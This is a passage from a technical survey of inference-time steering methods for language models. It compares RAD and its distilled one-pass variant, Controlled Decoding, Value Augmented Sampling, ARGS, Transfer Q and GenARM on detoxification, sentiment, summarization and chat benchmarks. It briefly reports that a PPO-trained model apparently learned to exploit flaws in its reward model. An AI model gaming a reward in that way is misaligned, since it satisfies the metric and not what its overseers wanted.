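At each β, RAD gets lower toxicity than the distilled scorer, but from β = 100 upwards it also has higher perplexity, so much of the difference is just stronger steering. With the 7B model, the distilled scorer reaches a toxicity of 0.142 at a perplexity of 25.3, and interpolating linearly between RAD's neighboring results gives a perplexity of 25.2 at the same toxicity. With the 13B model, both perplexities are 27.6. RAD is slightly better under mild steering of the 7B model, with lower toxicity and perplexity at β = 50. At β = 200 on the 13B model, the distilled scorer is probably better, with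 a toxicity of 0.108 at a perplexity of 36.9, whereas RAD's perplexity would be about 40 at that toxicity.

The gap is slightly smaller here than with GPT-2. The larger scorer may be the reason, but the base model and tokenizer changed too.

### Sentiment control, where the student beats its teacher

The sentiment experiments used GPT-2 Small to steer GPT-2 Large towards positive text. All rows in the table are for negative prompts and k = 20, and rows with similar positive rates are next to one another.

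| Scorer | β | Positive rate | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 20 | 35.4% | 14.87 | 0.92 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 30 | 35.2% | 14.11 | 0.92 |
| RAD | 30 | 43.9% | 17.36 | 0.87 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 40 | 43.6% | 15.74 | 0.89 |
| RAD-Q, labels only | 50 | 43.2% | 20.11 | 0.85 |
| RAD | 60 | 53.0% | 28.36 | 0.76 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 60 | 55.3% | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| RAD-Q, labels only | 60 | 47.2% | 23.07 | 0.82 |

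RAD-Q does better than RAD in all three pairs, and its advantage grows with the strength of steering. At a positive rate of about 44%, its perplexity is 1.6 points lower. At β = 60, it turns more prompts positive than RAD does, with a perplexity 8 points lower. At k = 40, RAD-Q reaches a positive rate of 61.4% with a perplexity of 28.2, while RAD reaches 60.7% with a perplexity of 41.6. This time, RAD-Q's MAUVE scores are better too.

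For neutral prompts, which are easier to turn positive, the student reaches 91.0% at a perplexity of 12.85. RAD reaches 92.7% at 14.87.

The student still does worse than Quark, the retraining method that learned from the judge's own scores. At Quark's perplexity of 14.5, the student would turn about 37% of negative prompts positive, compared with Quark's 47%. Troshin and colleagues tested the student only on steering towards positive text. RAD had more trouble turning positive prompts negative, and it is unclear whether the student would too.

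### Why copying RAD can work better than using the labels

RAD learned from the same kind of labels that a student could be trained on directly. Troshin and colleagues conjecture that imitating RAD still helps because RAD has already averaged conflicting labels. Suppose many reviews open with some version of "I bought this for my", and half of them turn out positive. Training on labels gives each opening a target of 0 or 1, depending on how that review ends, while RAD gives them all a target near 0.5. With unlimited data, both sets of targets would lead to the same predictions, but with limited data, the smoother targets make the right predictions easier to learn.

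The results fit this explanation fairly well. The product reviews have yes-or-no labels, so individual targets are very noisy, and distillation beats label training at nearly every steering strength. The toxicity labels are graded and mostly low, so there is less noise to remove, and distillation helps only when steering is strong.

However, the experiments change more than the source of the targets. Label training, unlike distillation, gives later positions more weight. In the sentiment test, the label-trained scorer was trained on Amazon reviews and then on SST-2 film reviews, while the distilled scorer was trained only on the Amazon reviews. Using RAD's position weights in distillation would easily remove the first difference.

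Averaging also can't explain why the student beats RAD, since the averages come from RAD. Perhaps RAD's scores contain errors that the simpler student cannot copy, and the penalty removes some others. RAD had no such penalty in training. If the penalty gives the student its advantage, adding it to RAD might restore RAD's lead, but Troshin and colleagues did not try this.

### What each part of the design contributes

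Troshin and colleagues removed the penalty from the distilled toxicity scorer, and then the baseline too. Both simpler versions still reduced toxicity, but with higher perplexity. In a plot of the scores for the whole vocabulary, averaged over 20 prompts, the scorer with the penalty gave most tokens nearly the same score. The scores were more spread out without the penalty.

The penalty's effect on generated text is a little surprising. With k = 20, a random token has about a 0.04% chance of being among the candidates, so the penalty almost never acts directly on a score that decoding will use. It must work through W and the network's other parameters, which all tokens share. Shrinking every change by the same factor would not help, since a larger β would undo it. If the benefit is real, the penalty must therefore shrink some changes more than others, presumably those with little support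 in the data.

Two further tests of the label-trained version used 1,000 prompts each. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, made the trade-off between toxicity and fluency slightly worse. Replacing the linear output with a small nonlinear network made almost no difference, so Troshin and colleagues recommend the simpler linear form.

The second result leaves open whether higher rank would help, because the added network still produces the scores from d numbers with a linear layer. The cap on rank is therefore practically unchanged. A fair test of rank would need a nonlinear step after the scorer has combined the prefix with each token.

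### Time per token

Troshin and colleagues measured the time per generated token for RAD and RAD-Q as k increased, while generating 25 continuations together. RAD's time increases with k because its scorer processes 500 new inputs per step at k = 20 and 1,000 at k = 40. RAD-Q's scorer processes 25 in both cases, so its time hardly depends on k.

Each candidate then needs only a dot product with its embedding. For 20 candidates, this takes about 15,000 multiplications, plus 590,000 to compute Wh(x), compared with about 85 million for the network itself. Scoring the entire vocabulary would take 38.6 million more, adding about 45% to the scorer's work, so RAD-Q looks up only the embeddings of the k candidates. An operator can still choose a much larger k for variety, because each extra candidate adds far less computation than it does in RAD.

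A later detoxification method edits the base model's internal representations instead of its logits. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing* (Xiao et al.) uses a reward model to guide these edits during generation. On eight models, the paper reports 62% less toxicity and 48% less inference time than leading baselines. The method needs access to the base model's internals, so it suits fewer situations than RAD-Q, which needs only the logits.

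### Spending the savings on a larger scorer

All of these comparisons use scorers of the same size for RAD and RAD-Q, so RAD uses about k times as much computation for scoring. If both methods were instead given the same amount of computation, RAD-Q's scorer could be larger. At k = 20, it could be 20 times larger, with 1.7 billion parameters instead of GPT-2 Small's 85 million, excluding embeddings.

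In the experiments above, this would be a strange way to use computation. A scorer with 1.7 billion parameters is more than twice the size of GPT-2 Large, and a scorer 20 times the size of TinyLlama would have 22 billion parameters, about three times as many as the 7B base model. The comparison makes more sense for a large base model. For one with 65 billion parameters, RAD with a GPT-2 Small scorer and a one-pass scorer with 1.7 billion parameters would each add only about 3% to the computation.

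Troshin and colleagues did not run a comparison at equal compute, and no one else appears to have published one. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who compared one-pass and per-candidate scorers, both built on 7-billion-parameter models, on writing summaries that a source article fully supports. Their simplest one-pass scorer did badly. It improved when they considered only the base model's most likely tokens, and again when they split the score into a baseline and a change that started at zero for every token, much as in RAD-Q. Training the two parts separately helped further, but the per-candidate scorer still did better.

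This result is less favorable to one-pass scorers than RAD-Q's, possibly because the task is harder. Whether a source supports a summary depends on the particular combination of words, while a rude word is rude in almost any context. Han and colleagues also did not train their one-pass scorer to copy the per-candidate one, the step that helped RAD-Q most under strong steering. Most importantly, their per-candidate scorer used many times more computation, so its better results don't show which design is better with the same amount of computation.

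Some evidence suggests that a larger scorer would be more accurate. When Han and colleagues steered a 7B chat model with per-candidate scorers of different sizes, steering with a 1-billion-parameter scorer won 68% of comparisons with the unsteered model, and steering with a 7-billion-parameter scorer did better. But *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) reports that reward models with 400 million parameters rival models over 175 times larger on tests of reasoning and safety preferences. Those small models read text in both directions, so using them as scorers in RAD would lose the benefit of its cache, but their results suggest that a twentyfold increase in size may bring only a modest gain.

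A larger student would also need better training targets. If it only copied a GPT-2 Small teacher, most of its extra capacity would go to reproducing the teacher's mistakes more exactly. A developer could train a large version of RAD, use it once to score the training texts, and distil it into a one-pass scorer of the same size. The large teacher would be slow, but it would not run during generation.

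Methods that require equal computation can also differ in waiting time. At 16-bit precision, a GPU must read about 3.4 gigabytes of weights at every step for a scorer with 1.7 billion parameters, but only about 0.17 gigabytes for GPT-2 Small. On a lightly used GPU, the large one-pass scorer could therefore be slower than RAD, unless the system has enough hardware to run it alongside the base model.

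## Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling: learning scores from sampled continuations

RAD and RAD-Q learned from human-written comments and reviews. Two methods from 2024 instead train the scorer on many responses sampled from the base model. A full-response reward model, which judges only finished responses, rates each one, and the scorer learns to predict that rating from an unfinished response. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, and Han and colleagues, with Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), developed this idea independently.

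### Deriving the steering rule

Both methods start from the value of a prefix, which they define as the average reward when the base model writes the rest:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\bigl[\, r(x, y) \,\bigr]$$

Here x is the prefix, y is the rest of the response and r is the reward of the finished text. If the base model completes a half-written answer 100 times and the rewards average 0.6, the value of that half-written answer is about 0.6.

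At each step, the system should choose next-token probabilities π that lead to high values but stay close to the base model's probabilities p. Mudgal and colleagues express this as an expected value minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_v \pi(v)\, V(x, v) \;-\; \sum_v \pi(v) \log \frac{\pi(v)}{p(v)}$$

V(x, v) is the value of the prefix with token v attached, and the second sum is the KL divergence. Now define a distribution q by multiplying each base probability by e to the power of β times the value, and dividing by the total Z:

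$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\, e^{\beta V(x, v)}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The second equation is the first objective rearranged. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore π = q, which is the usual steering rule with the value as the score.

If the rewards in the café example are values, leaving the base model unchanged gives J = 0.83 at β = 2. Always choosing "great" gives 0.70, because the large KL penalty outweighs the higher value. The steered probabilities (0.22, 0.67 and 0.11) give 1.10, the highest possible J.

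### Where the derivation stops

This objective covers one token at a time. The value is calculated as if the unsteered base model will write everything after the next token, but the system will steer those tokens too. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is narrower than the usual whole-response objective. Han and colleagues present the same rule as the solution for whole responses, which is not true in general.

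Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give a counterexample. One token always leads to a reward of 0.1. Another leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise to 0, so its value is only 0.05. As β grows, the rule settles on the first token and a reward of 0.1. A system that will also steer the later choices should take the second token and then pick the branch that earns 1. For whole responses, the correct score is

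$$Q^*(x, v) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\bigl[\, e^{\beta\, r(x, v, y)} \,\bigr]$$

This gives the second token about 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.70 at β = 10. (Averaging can undervalue a prefix with a few excellent continuations, and some later scorers use the best continuation instead.)

For rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, both rules need only the probability of success after each token. They rank the tokens identically but differ in how strongly they favor the better ones. Suppose two candidates have success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. At β = 10, the average-value rule multiplies the odds of the better one by e³, or about 20. The exact rule multiplies them by almost exactly 2, and raising β further hardly changes that factor. As β goes to infinity, the exact rule becomes FUDGE's original rule, which multiplies each base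 probability by the probability of success.

The experiments support this. Zhou and colleagues used a Llama 3.2 1B scorer to steer Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model solved 69.1% of the problems, the average-value rule 77.8% and their own method 78.4%. The KL divergence from the base model was 6.39 for the average-value rule and 2.65 for their method. At high β, the average-value rule moved so far from the base model that it did worse than no steering. Their method also trains the scorer differently, so the formula may not account for the whole gap.

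### One target for both kinds of scorer

Reinforcement learning distinguishes the value of a state from the value of an action in a state, because actions can have uncertain results. A robot that tries to step forward may slip. Text generation has no such uncertainty, since choosing token v after prefix x always produces the text x followed by v. Han and colleagues use this to equate the two:

$$Q(v \mid x) = V(x, v)$$

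A per-candidate scorer computes the right-hand side, and a one-pass scorer computes the left-hand side. Both have the same correct outputs and differ only in the form of the function used to compute them.

The values of neighboring prefixes also have to agree with each other. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$V(x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, V(x, v)$$

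In the café example, "The food at the new café was" would have a value of 0.41. This relation gives a second way to train a scorer.

### Regression, bootstrapping and mixtures of the two

The simpler of the two training methods in Controlled Decoding is regression, which uses the finished response's rating as the target for every prefix of that response. Mudgal and colleagues call it CD-FUDGE because it applies FUDGE's training scheme to the base model's own text. Any single rating may be far from the prefix's value, but the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average rating. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the training signal is correct on average.

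Sampled continuations can give a very noisy training signal, though. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much one token matters when a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, solves mathematical problems. They chose 500 points where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token, and had it finish the solution 128 times after each plausible candidate. The success rates of the best and worst candidates at a point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. Part of that difference is noise, because a success rate near 50% measured over 128 attempts typically varies by about 4 points by chance. Simulations showed that chance could not explain all the variation. Measuring a 7-point difference between two candidates with reasonable confidence would take about 400 completions of each. A scorer trained by regression usually sees only one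 completion per prefix, so it has to generalize from similar prefixes.

The second method, CD-Q, reduces the noise by bootstrapping, which means training the scorer on targets computed from its own predictions. The target for an unfinished prefix is the weighted average in the last equation, computed from the scorer's current predictions for all possible next tokens. Only finished responses use the actual reward as the target. Reward information therefore has to spread backwards from the end of the text during training, along with any early errors. However, the scorer can learn from any rated responses, including ones the base model did not write, as long as the base model's probabilities are available during training.

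VAS mixes the two using an older temporal-difference technique called TD(λ). Its target is a weighted average of the scorer's predictions one token later, two tokens later and so on, and the final reward. The parameter λ controls the weights. At λ = 0 the target is the prediction one token later, and at λ = 1 it is the final reward. Han and colleagues mostly used 0.95. At that value, by the standard formula, the final reward makes up 63% of the target ten tokens before the end of a response but less than 1% a hundred tokens before. Setting λ to 0 made their results slightly worse on a summarization task, and setting it to 1 made them worse on a chat task, so the mixture seems to help.

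More data helped too. As the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the scorer's mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the average reward of the steered text rose from 0.29 to 0.41. Han and colleagues measured that error by comparing the scorer's predictions for half-written responses with the average reward of ten completions.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects that regression pulls every prefix of a response towards the same reward, although some tokens matter more than others. It proposes a loss that only requires the predictions to match the reward in aggregate. The objection is fair for a single response, but over many responses regression learns different values for different prefixes. Predictions can also satisfy the proposed loss while being wrong for individual prefixes.

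A more serious weakness is that the scorer learns from the base model's text but then scores steered text. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) argues that this mismatch limited earlier methods and proposes retraining the scorer in rounds. Zhou and colleagues also retrain in rounds. Their steered system writes the first part of a response and the base model finishes it, so the scorer trains on prefixes like those it will score in use. A second round of training raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on held-out GSM8K problems and from 67.4% to 68.5% on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Further rounds brought no major improvement.

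### Controlled Decoding: choosing whole blocks

Controlled Decoding can steer token by token, with one scorer call per token. It can also score blocks of tokens, which gave its best results.

Blockwise selection is a variation on Best-of-N, which chooses among N complete responses. Best-of-N needs rapidly increasing computation to move its output further from what the base model usually writes, because the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Going from 50 responses to 500 multiplies the work by ten but raises this limit only from 2.9 to 5.2.

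In the blockwise version, the base model writes K possible continuations of M tokens each. The scorer rates each one, the program keeps the best, and the base model continues from there. Suppose a response has 96 tokens, with M = 32 and K = 6. The base model generates as many tokens as it would for Best-of-6, but the program picks the best of six blocks three times instead of picking the best of six responses once. The KL divergence is at most 0.96 per block, or 2.9 in total, which is about the same limit as for Best-of-50.

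The user can also start reading after the first block, while Best-of-N must finish every response before showing anything. Blockwise selection doesn't need the base model's logits, so it could work through an API that returns only text, if the API can continue a partial answer.

Mudgal and colleagues tested these methods on PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest of Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023, with a scorer fine-tuned from the same model. They plotted the improvement against KL divergence. Their main claim, that blockwise selection matches Best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples, comes from a test in which the reward was the length of the response. In that test, CD-Q with K = 6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as Best-of-50, with about eight times fewer samples. Blocks chosen by the CD-FUDGE scorer did clearly worse, probably because its predictions of length were much noisier.

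Length is an unusually easy reward because it has no noise and each block adds to it directly. In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, judged by a larger PaLM 2 model, blockwise selection did much better than retraining with PPO or IPO (a method that learns from preferences between pairs of responses). It did worse than Best-of-N both in that test and on summaries of Reddit posts. Steering token by token improved little on the other methods in the dialogue test.

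The quality of the scorer probably explains the shortfall. The reward model picked the response that people preferred in 70.9% of held-out pairs, while the two scorers did so in about 63%, even when scoring finished responses. Guessing would give 50%. Best-of-N uses the reward model directly, whereas blockwise selection has to use a less accurate scorer. Results on this task improved with block size up to 32 tokens, the largest tested, which makes sense if the scores are unreliable, because larger blocks require fewer of them.

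The blockwise KL figures are upper bounds, so the plots may understate how well the method does at a given true divergence. The scorers also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without being retrained, and blockwise selection did about as well as Best-of-N there on both length and dialogue. Blockwise selection also combined well with DPO, another method that retrains the model on preferences. With a DPO model, it needed only 8 blocks per step to roughly match the result that took 32 with the original model. But when Mudgal and colleagues gave blockwise selection and Best-of-N the same DPO model and four samples each, the two tied on dialogue quality.

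### Value Augmented Sampling: a large scorer for every candidate

VAS steers token by token with a per-candidate scorer, as RAD does, but treats the cutoff differently. Tokens outside the top k remain possible, and each gets the average value of the k candidates as its score:

$$\bar V(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k} V(x, v)$$

The text got considerably worse in a test without this adjustment. If unscored tokens kept their old logits, their probability relative to the scored candidates would depend on the reward's zero point. At β = 5, candidates with values around 0.6 would become about 20 times more likely relative to all the unscored tokens, and candidates with values around −0.6 would become about 20 times less likely. Using the average value for unscored tokens removes this dependence.

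Han and colleagues first applied VAS to one-sentence summaries, using a 2023 LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters as the base model and another as the scorer. Three reward models rated whether a summary was faithful to its source, covered the main ideas and was concise. GPT-4 then compared summaries from VAS with those from other methods. The table shows how often it chose the VAS summary.

| Compared with | Faithfulness | Main ideas | Conciseness |
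|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered base model | 73.1% | 77.0% | 74.9% |
| PPO | 64.8% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| PPO with tree search | 62.2% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| FUDGE | 59.2% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.7% | 48.3% | 49.2% |

VAS therefore performed about as well as Best-of-128. PPO achieved a higher reward than VAS on conciseness, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from VAS, which suggests that PPO had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. The comparison with FUDGE is less informative because FUDGE's classifier was trained on human labels rather than the reward that VAS maximized.

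In the chat test, VAS did at least as well as Best-of-128 and beat DPO in 55% of comparisons. The PPO results mean little because Han and colleagues could not get PPO to train stably, despite trying three implementations and more than 20 settings. VAS also did less damage to unrelated abilities than DPO. With the two methods set to equal win rates in chat, VAS answered 31.1% of multiple-choice medical questions correctly and DPO 25.9%, compared with 33.8% for the base model.

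RAD's formula for computation relative to unsteered generation, 1 + kn/m (where n and m are the sizes of the scorer and the base model), also applies to VAS. With k = 20 and a scorer as large as the base model, VAS takes 21 times as much computation as unsteered generation. Best-of-128 takes at least 128 times as much, and 128/21 is about 6, which matches the saving Han and colleagues report. In measurements on one GPU, VAS ran 4.4 times as fast as Best-of-128, not counting the time Best-of-128 needs to rate its responses.

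VAS needs little computation only in comparison with an alternative that needs a great deal, and a DPO model needs no extra computation once trained. A scorer with 1 billion parameters would lower the factor from 21 to about 4 but reduce quality somewhat. Using fewer candidates would also help. In a test on conciseness at β = 5, k = 10 and k = 20 did better than k = 100 and k = 200, perhaps because a small k keeps the text closer to the base model's.

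Because the value is an average, the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their values. An operator can therefore train one scorer per reward and add the scores with any weights during generation. Han and colleagues used this method to improve all three qualities of the summaries at once, while PPO trained on the combined reward neglected one. Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty to stop helpful answers from getting longer, but this made the answers somewhat less helpful. Scores can't be added this way under the exact rule for whole responses, because it uses the logarithm of an average. Computation also rises with the number of rewards, since each scorer has to rate the candidates.

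### Steering GPT-3.5 through an API

Han and colleagues also steered a model whose weights they did not have. The task was to turn a request for a home into a sequence of calls to a property-search program. They collected 8,000 queries with GPT-3.5's answers, marked each answer as a success or failure, and trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer on these labels. During generation, OpenAI's API supplied the five most likely next tokens, and their method picked the one with the highest combined score.

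With only a description of the program in the prompt, the scorer raised the success rate from 17.4% to 27.9%. With one worked example added, the scorer raised it from 62.8% to 84.5%. The worked example alone helped more than the scorer alone, but using both worked much better than using either one.

The experiment shows that five candidates can be enough for a narrow task with a rigid format. It is weaker evidence for open-ended writing, where a good continuation may often rank sixth or lower. The approach is also awkward to run, because the program must send a new request whenever it chooses a different token from the one the API picked. Most leading commercial models no longer provide the token probabilities the approach needs.

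### Are per-candidate scorers easier to learn?

Han and colleagues ran their scorer 20 times per generated token, once for each candidate, because they had failed to train a one-pass scorer that worked as well. They attributed the failure to the one-pass scorer's output layer, which has separate weights for each of 32,000 tokens. Training hardly adjusts the weights for rare tokens. A per-candidate scorer reads the token as input instead, and almost all of its weights are pretrained and shared across tokens.

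Han and colleagues' experiments support part of this. They trained the one-pass scorer by bootstrapping, either from the average of its predictions over the entire vocabulary, as CD-Q does, or from its prediction for only the token that came next. The full average should be less noisy, but it did much worse. They suspect that it lets bad predictions for rare tokens into the training targets. When they restricted steering to the most likely tokens, performance changed little as they raised the cutoff to about 2,000 tokens, then fell beyond that. Unreliable scores for rare tokens would explain both results, but they did not measure the errors for rare and common tokens separately. They show these results only for faithfulness in summaries, and say that the other two rewards behaved similarly.

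Bad scores for rare tokens also can't fully explain the per-candidate scorer's lead, since the lead remained after the cutoff removed those tokens.

Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in 2025. They built both kinds of scorer on Llama 3.2 1B, with the same training procedure, and tested them on held-out problems. The per-candidate scorer led by 82.3% to 81.4% on GSM8K and by 67.4% to 66.4% on MATH. They suggest it did better because it has slightly fewer parameters and does more computation per token, but they did not test either explanation. The lead is also small for the size of the test. They held out a tenth of GSM8K's training problems, or about 750, so 0.9 points is about seven problems.

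This gap looks much smaller than the one in the summarization experiments, although the scales differ. The difference may be because Zhou and colleagues kept the language model's pretrained output layer in their one-pass scorer, while Han and colleagues used a new one. Like RAD-Q's frozen embeddings, a pretrained layer lets the scorer apply what it learns about common tokens to similar rare ones. If this explanation is right, one-pass scorers are hard to train mainly when they must learn about every token from scratch.

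The 2026 measurements on Qwen3-1.7B provide indirect evidence for the same view. Yang and colleagues trained linear predictors on the model's internal representations to tell which of two candidates led to more correct answers. One predictor read the representation after the model had processed the candidate, as a per-candidate scorer does. Another multiplied the prefix's representation by the candidate's output vector, number by number, and took a weighted sum, which is a restricted version of RAD-Q's formula. Processing the candidate gave no advantage here, as the first predictor scored 58.7% and the second 59.2%, where 50% is chance.

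However, both results are barely better than guessing, and both are the best of many combinations of layer and size that Yang and colleagues tried on the same data. The predictors also used only what a frozen model had already computed, and training a whole scorer could favor either form. Still, using such a weak predictor to choose the next token at up to 64 uncertain points in a solution raised accuracy from 50.2% to 54.5%, compared with 51.8% for choosing at random among the plausible candidates.

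None of these tests gives the two kinds of scorer equal computation, so it is still unclear whether per-candidate scorers are easier to learn. But running them has become more efficient. Zhou and colleagues feed the prefix and the 20 most likely tokens to the scorer together, and block attention between the candidates so that each attends only to the prefix and itself. One forward pass then produces the same 20 scores as 20 separate runs, without 20 copies of the cache.

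## GenARM and later one-pass scorers trained on preferences

Datasets for making chat models more helpful or less harmful usually consist of comparisons. Each entry has a prompt, two finished answers and a label for the one that people preferred. A full-response reward model learns from these comparisons by minimizing

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

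Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected answer and r is the reward. A reward one point higher than the other answer's corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer that answer.

Preference labels cover only finished answers, but guided decoding needs a score for every possible next token. Controlled Decoding and Value Augmented Sampling add a training stage in which a scorer learns to provide these scores from sampled answers that the reward model has rated. ARGS, Transfer Q and GenARM skip this stage.

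### ARGS: rating unfinished answers

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) appends each of the top k candidate tokens to the prefix, scores the unfinished text with a reward model trained on full responses, and adds β times that reward to the base model's score for the token. RAD uses the same loop, but its scorer is trained on unfinished text.

The main ARGS experiment steered a LLaMA 7B model with k = 10 and β = 1.5. The reward model was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset with 112,000 training comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For 64% of 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the steered answer at least as highly as one from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Against top-k and nucleus sampling, the figures were 54% and 55%. These percentages count ties in ARGS's favor, so it may have had no real lead over ordinary sampling.

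The reward model is trained to rate only finished answers, so its rating of "The best way to apologize is to" is an extrapolation. Errors in these ratings do harm when they differ between the ten candidates. For example, a full stop makes a text look finished, so it might get a higher rating than a comma that leads into a useful explanation. A constant penalty for being unfinished would do no harm, because it would cancel when the candidates are compared.

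The ARGS experiments contain a sign of this problem. Khanov and colleagues rated the finished answers with the same reward model that had steered them. The average reward rose with β up to a point and then fell, so high ratings along the way did not reliably lead to a high rating at the end. (Very strong steering can also fail with accurate scores, so this evidence is suggestive only.)

### Transfer Q: finishing the answer first

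*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) has the reward model rate finished answers. For each of ten candidates, a language model writes the rest of the answer, and the reward model's rating of the full answer becomes the candidate's score.

A model already tuned on preferences, for instance with DPO, writes the rest of the response. Controlled Decoding's values assume that the unsteered base model will write everything after the next token, but a tuned model's continuation is closer to what a steered system would write. If the only available tuned model learned a different reward, the method reweights each rating by how much more likely the continuation would be under a model tuned for the target reward than under the available one.

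Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the method can lose compared with always giving the best answer. If p is the base model's probability of writing that answer, the loss is at most −log p divided by the tuning strength, minus a term that is never negative. For a 128-token answer with a typical probability of 0.37 per token, −log p is about 128, so with a tuning strength of 10 the first part of the bound is about 13 points. A one-point difference corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer, so the theorem guarantees little unless the base model is already quite likely to write the best answer.

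The method also takes a lot of computation. Completing ten candidates at every step of a 128-token answer means generating about 81,000 extra tokens. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method's actual implementation stops each completion after 20 tokens, which reduces the total to about 25,600 but means the reward model is again rating unfinished text.

### GenARM: a second language model as the reward

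Xu and colleagues instead changed the form of the reward. In GenARM, the reward of a finished answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that a second language model, π_r, assigns to its tokens:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x)$$

The loss is the usual one for comparisons, with a constant c that controls the scale:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(c\,\bigl[\log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

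The log-probability of a long answer is a large negative number, so c is small (0.05 in the main experiment). If the preferred answer has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −120, multiplying by c reduces the difference from 20 to 1, and the loss is 0.31. DPO uses nearly the same loss but first subtracts the log-probabilities of a reference model, normally the base model. GenARM omits the reference model, so the same scorer can steer different base models.

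Because the reward is a sum over tokens, each possible next token has its own score as soon as the scorer has read the prefix. The system samples from

$$\tilde p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\beta}$$

This is the standard steering rule with log π_r as the score, and it takes one forward pass of each model per token. If π_r assigned probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to "awful", "great" and "okay" in the café example, "great" would rise from 0.33 to 0.69 at β = 1.

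Training pushes the total reward for the preferred answer above the total for the other without labels for individual tokens, so the scorer has to learn which tokens are responsible. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers about dealing with people who disagree with you. The trained scorer gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in the other.

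### The theorem and its limits

Xu and colleagues prove that a scorer whose reward is a sum of log-probabilities can, in principle, steer the base model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model can. This holds even though such a reward can never be positive and e to the power of the reward must add up to 1 over all possible answers.

Call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Such a difference cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and it cancels again when the steered probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Now take any reward r and define

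$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)}}{\sum_z e^{r(x, z)}}, \qquad \log \pi_r(y \mid x) = r(x, y) - \log \sum_z e^{r(x, z)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers, so the last term depends only on the prompt, and log π_r is equivalent to r. Any distribution over finished answers can also be written as a product of next-token probabilities, which are what a language model outputs. A language model could therefore represent π_r and replace the original reward.

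Troshin and colleagues reply that this holds only for a universal approximator, a model that can produce any logits. A real one-pass scorer computes its logits from a single vector, so the rank limit applies to it.

The proof also leaves a gap between finished answers and single tokens. Suppose the base model is equally likely to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", and each opening has two possible endings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The more likely ending makes the answer good after "No" but bad after "Yes", and the less likely ending does the opposite. Let e to the power of the reward be 9 for good answers and 1 for bad ones.

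| Answer | Base probability | e^r | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, bad ending | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Yes, good ending | 0.05 | 9 | 0.45 |
| No, good ending | 0.45 | 9 | 4.05 |
| No, bad ending | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

At β = 1 the correct distribution is proportional to the last column, so the answer should begin with "No" 82% of the time. The π_r from the proof doesn't weight endings by how likely the base model is to write them. The values of e^r add up to 10 for each opening, so π_r assigns both a probability of 0.5. GenARM's sampling rule would therefore leave "Yes" and "No" equally likely.

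A different π_r would give the right result, but the preference loss does not lead to it. Real scorers start as language models and train on plausible answers, so they probably give less weight to implausible endings than this π_r does. The size of the error in practice is unclear.

### GenARM compared with earlier methods

Xu and colleagues followed the ARGS setup, with a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B as the base model and a scorer of the same size. GPT-4 compared the answers to 300 HH-RLHF prompts with those of a DPO-tuned model. The table includes CARDS, which generates short segments and keeps only those with a high enough reward. The times are for a 128-token answer on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU.

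| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 7.74 |
| Transfer Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 130.53 |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 87.09 |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 7.28 |

GenARM leads DPO by about nine prompts out of 300. Chance would typically shift the difference by about 17, so the two are tied. GenARM has a much clearer advantage over the other steering methods, beating ARGS on 65% of prompts and losing on 26%, and beating CARDS on 55% and losing on 40%.

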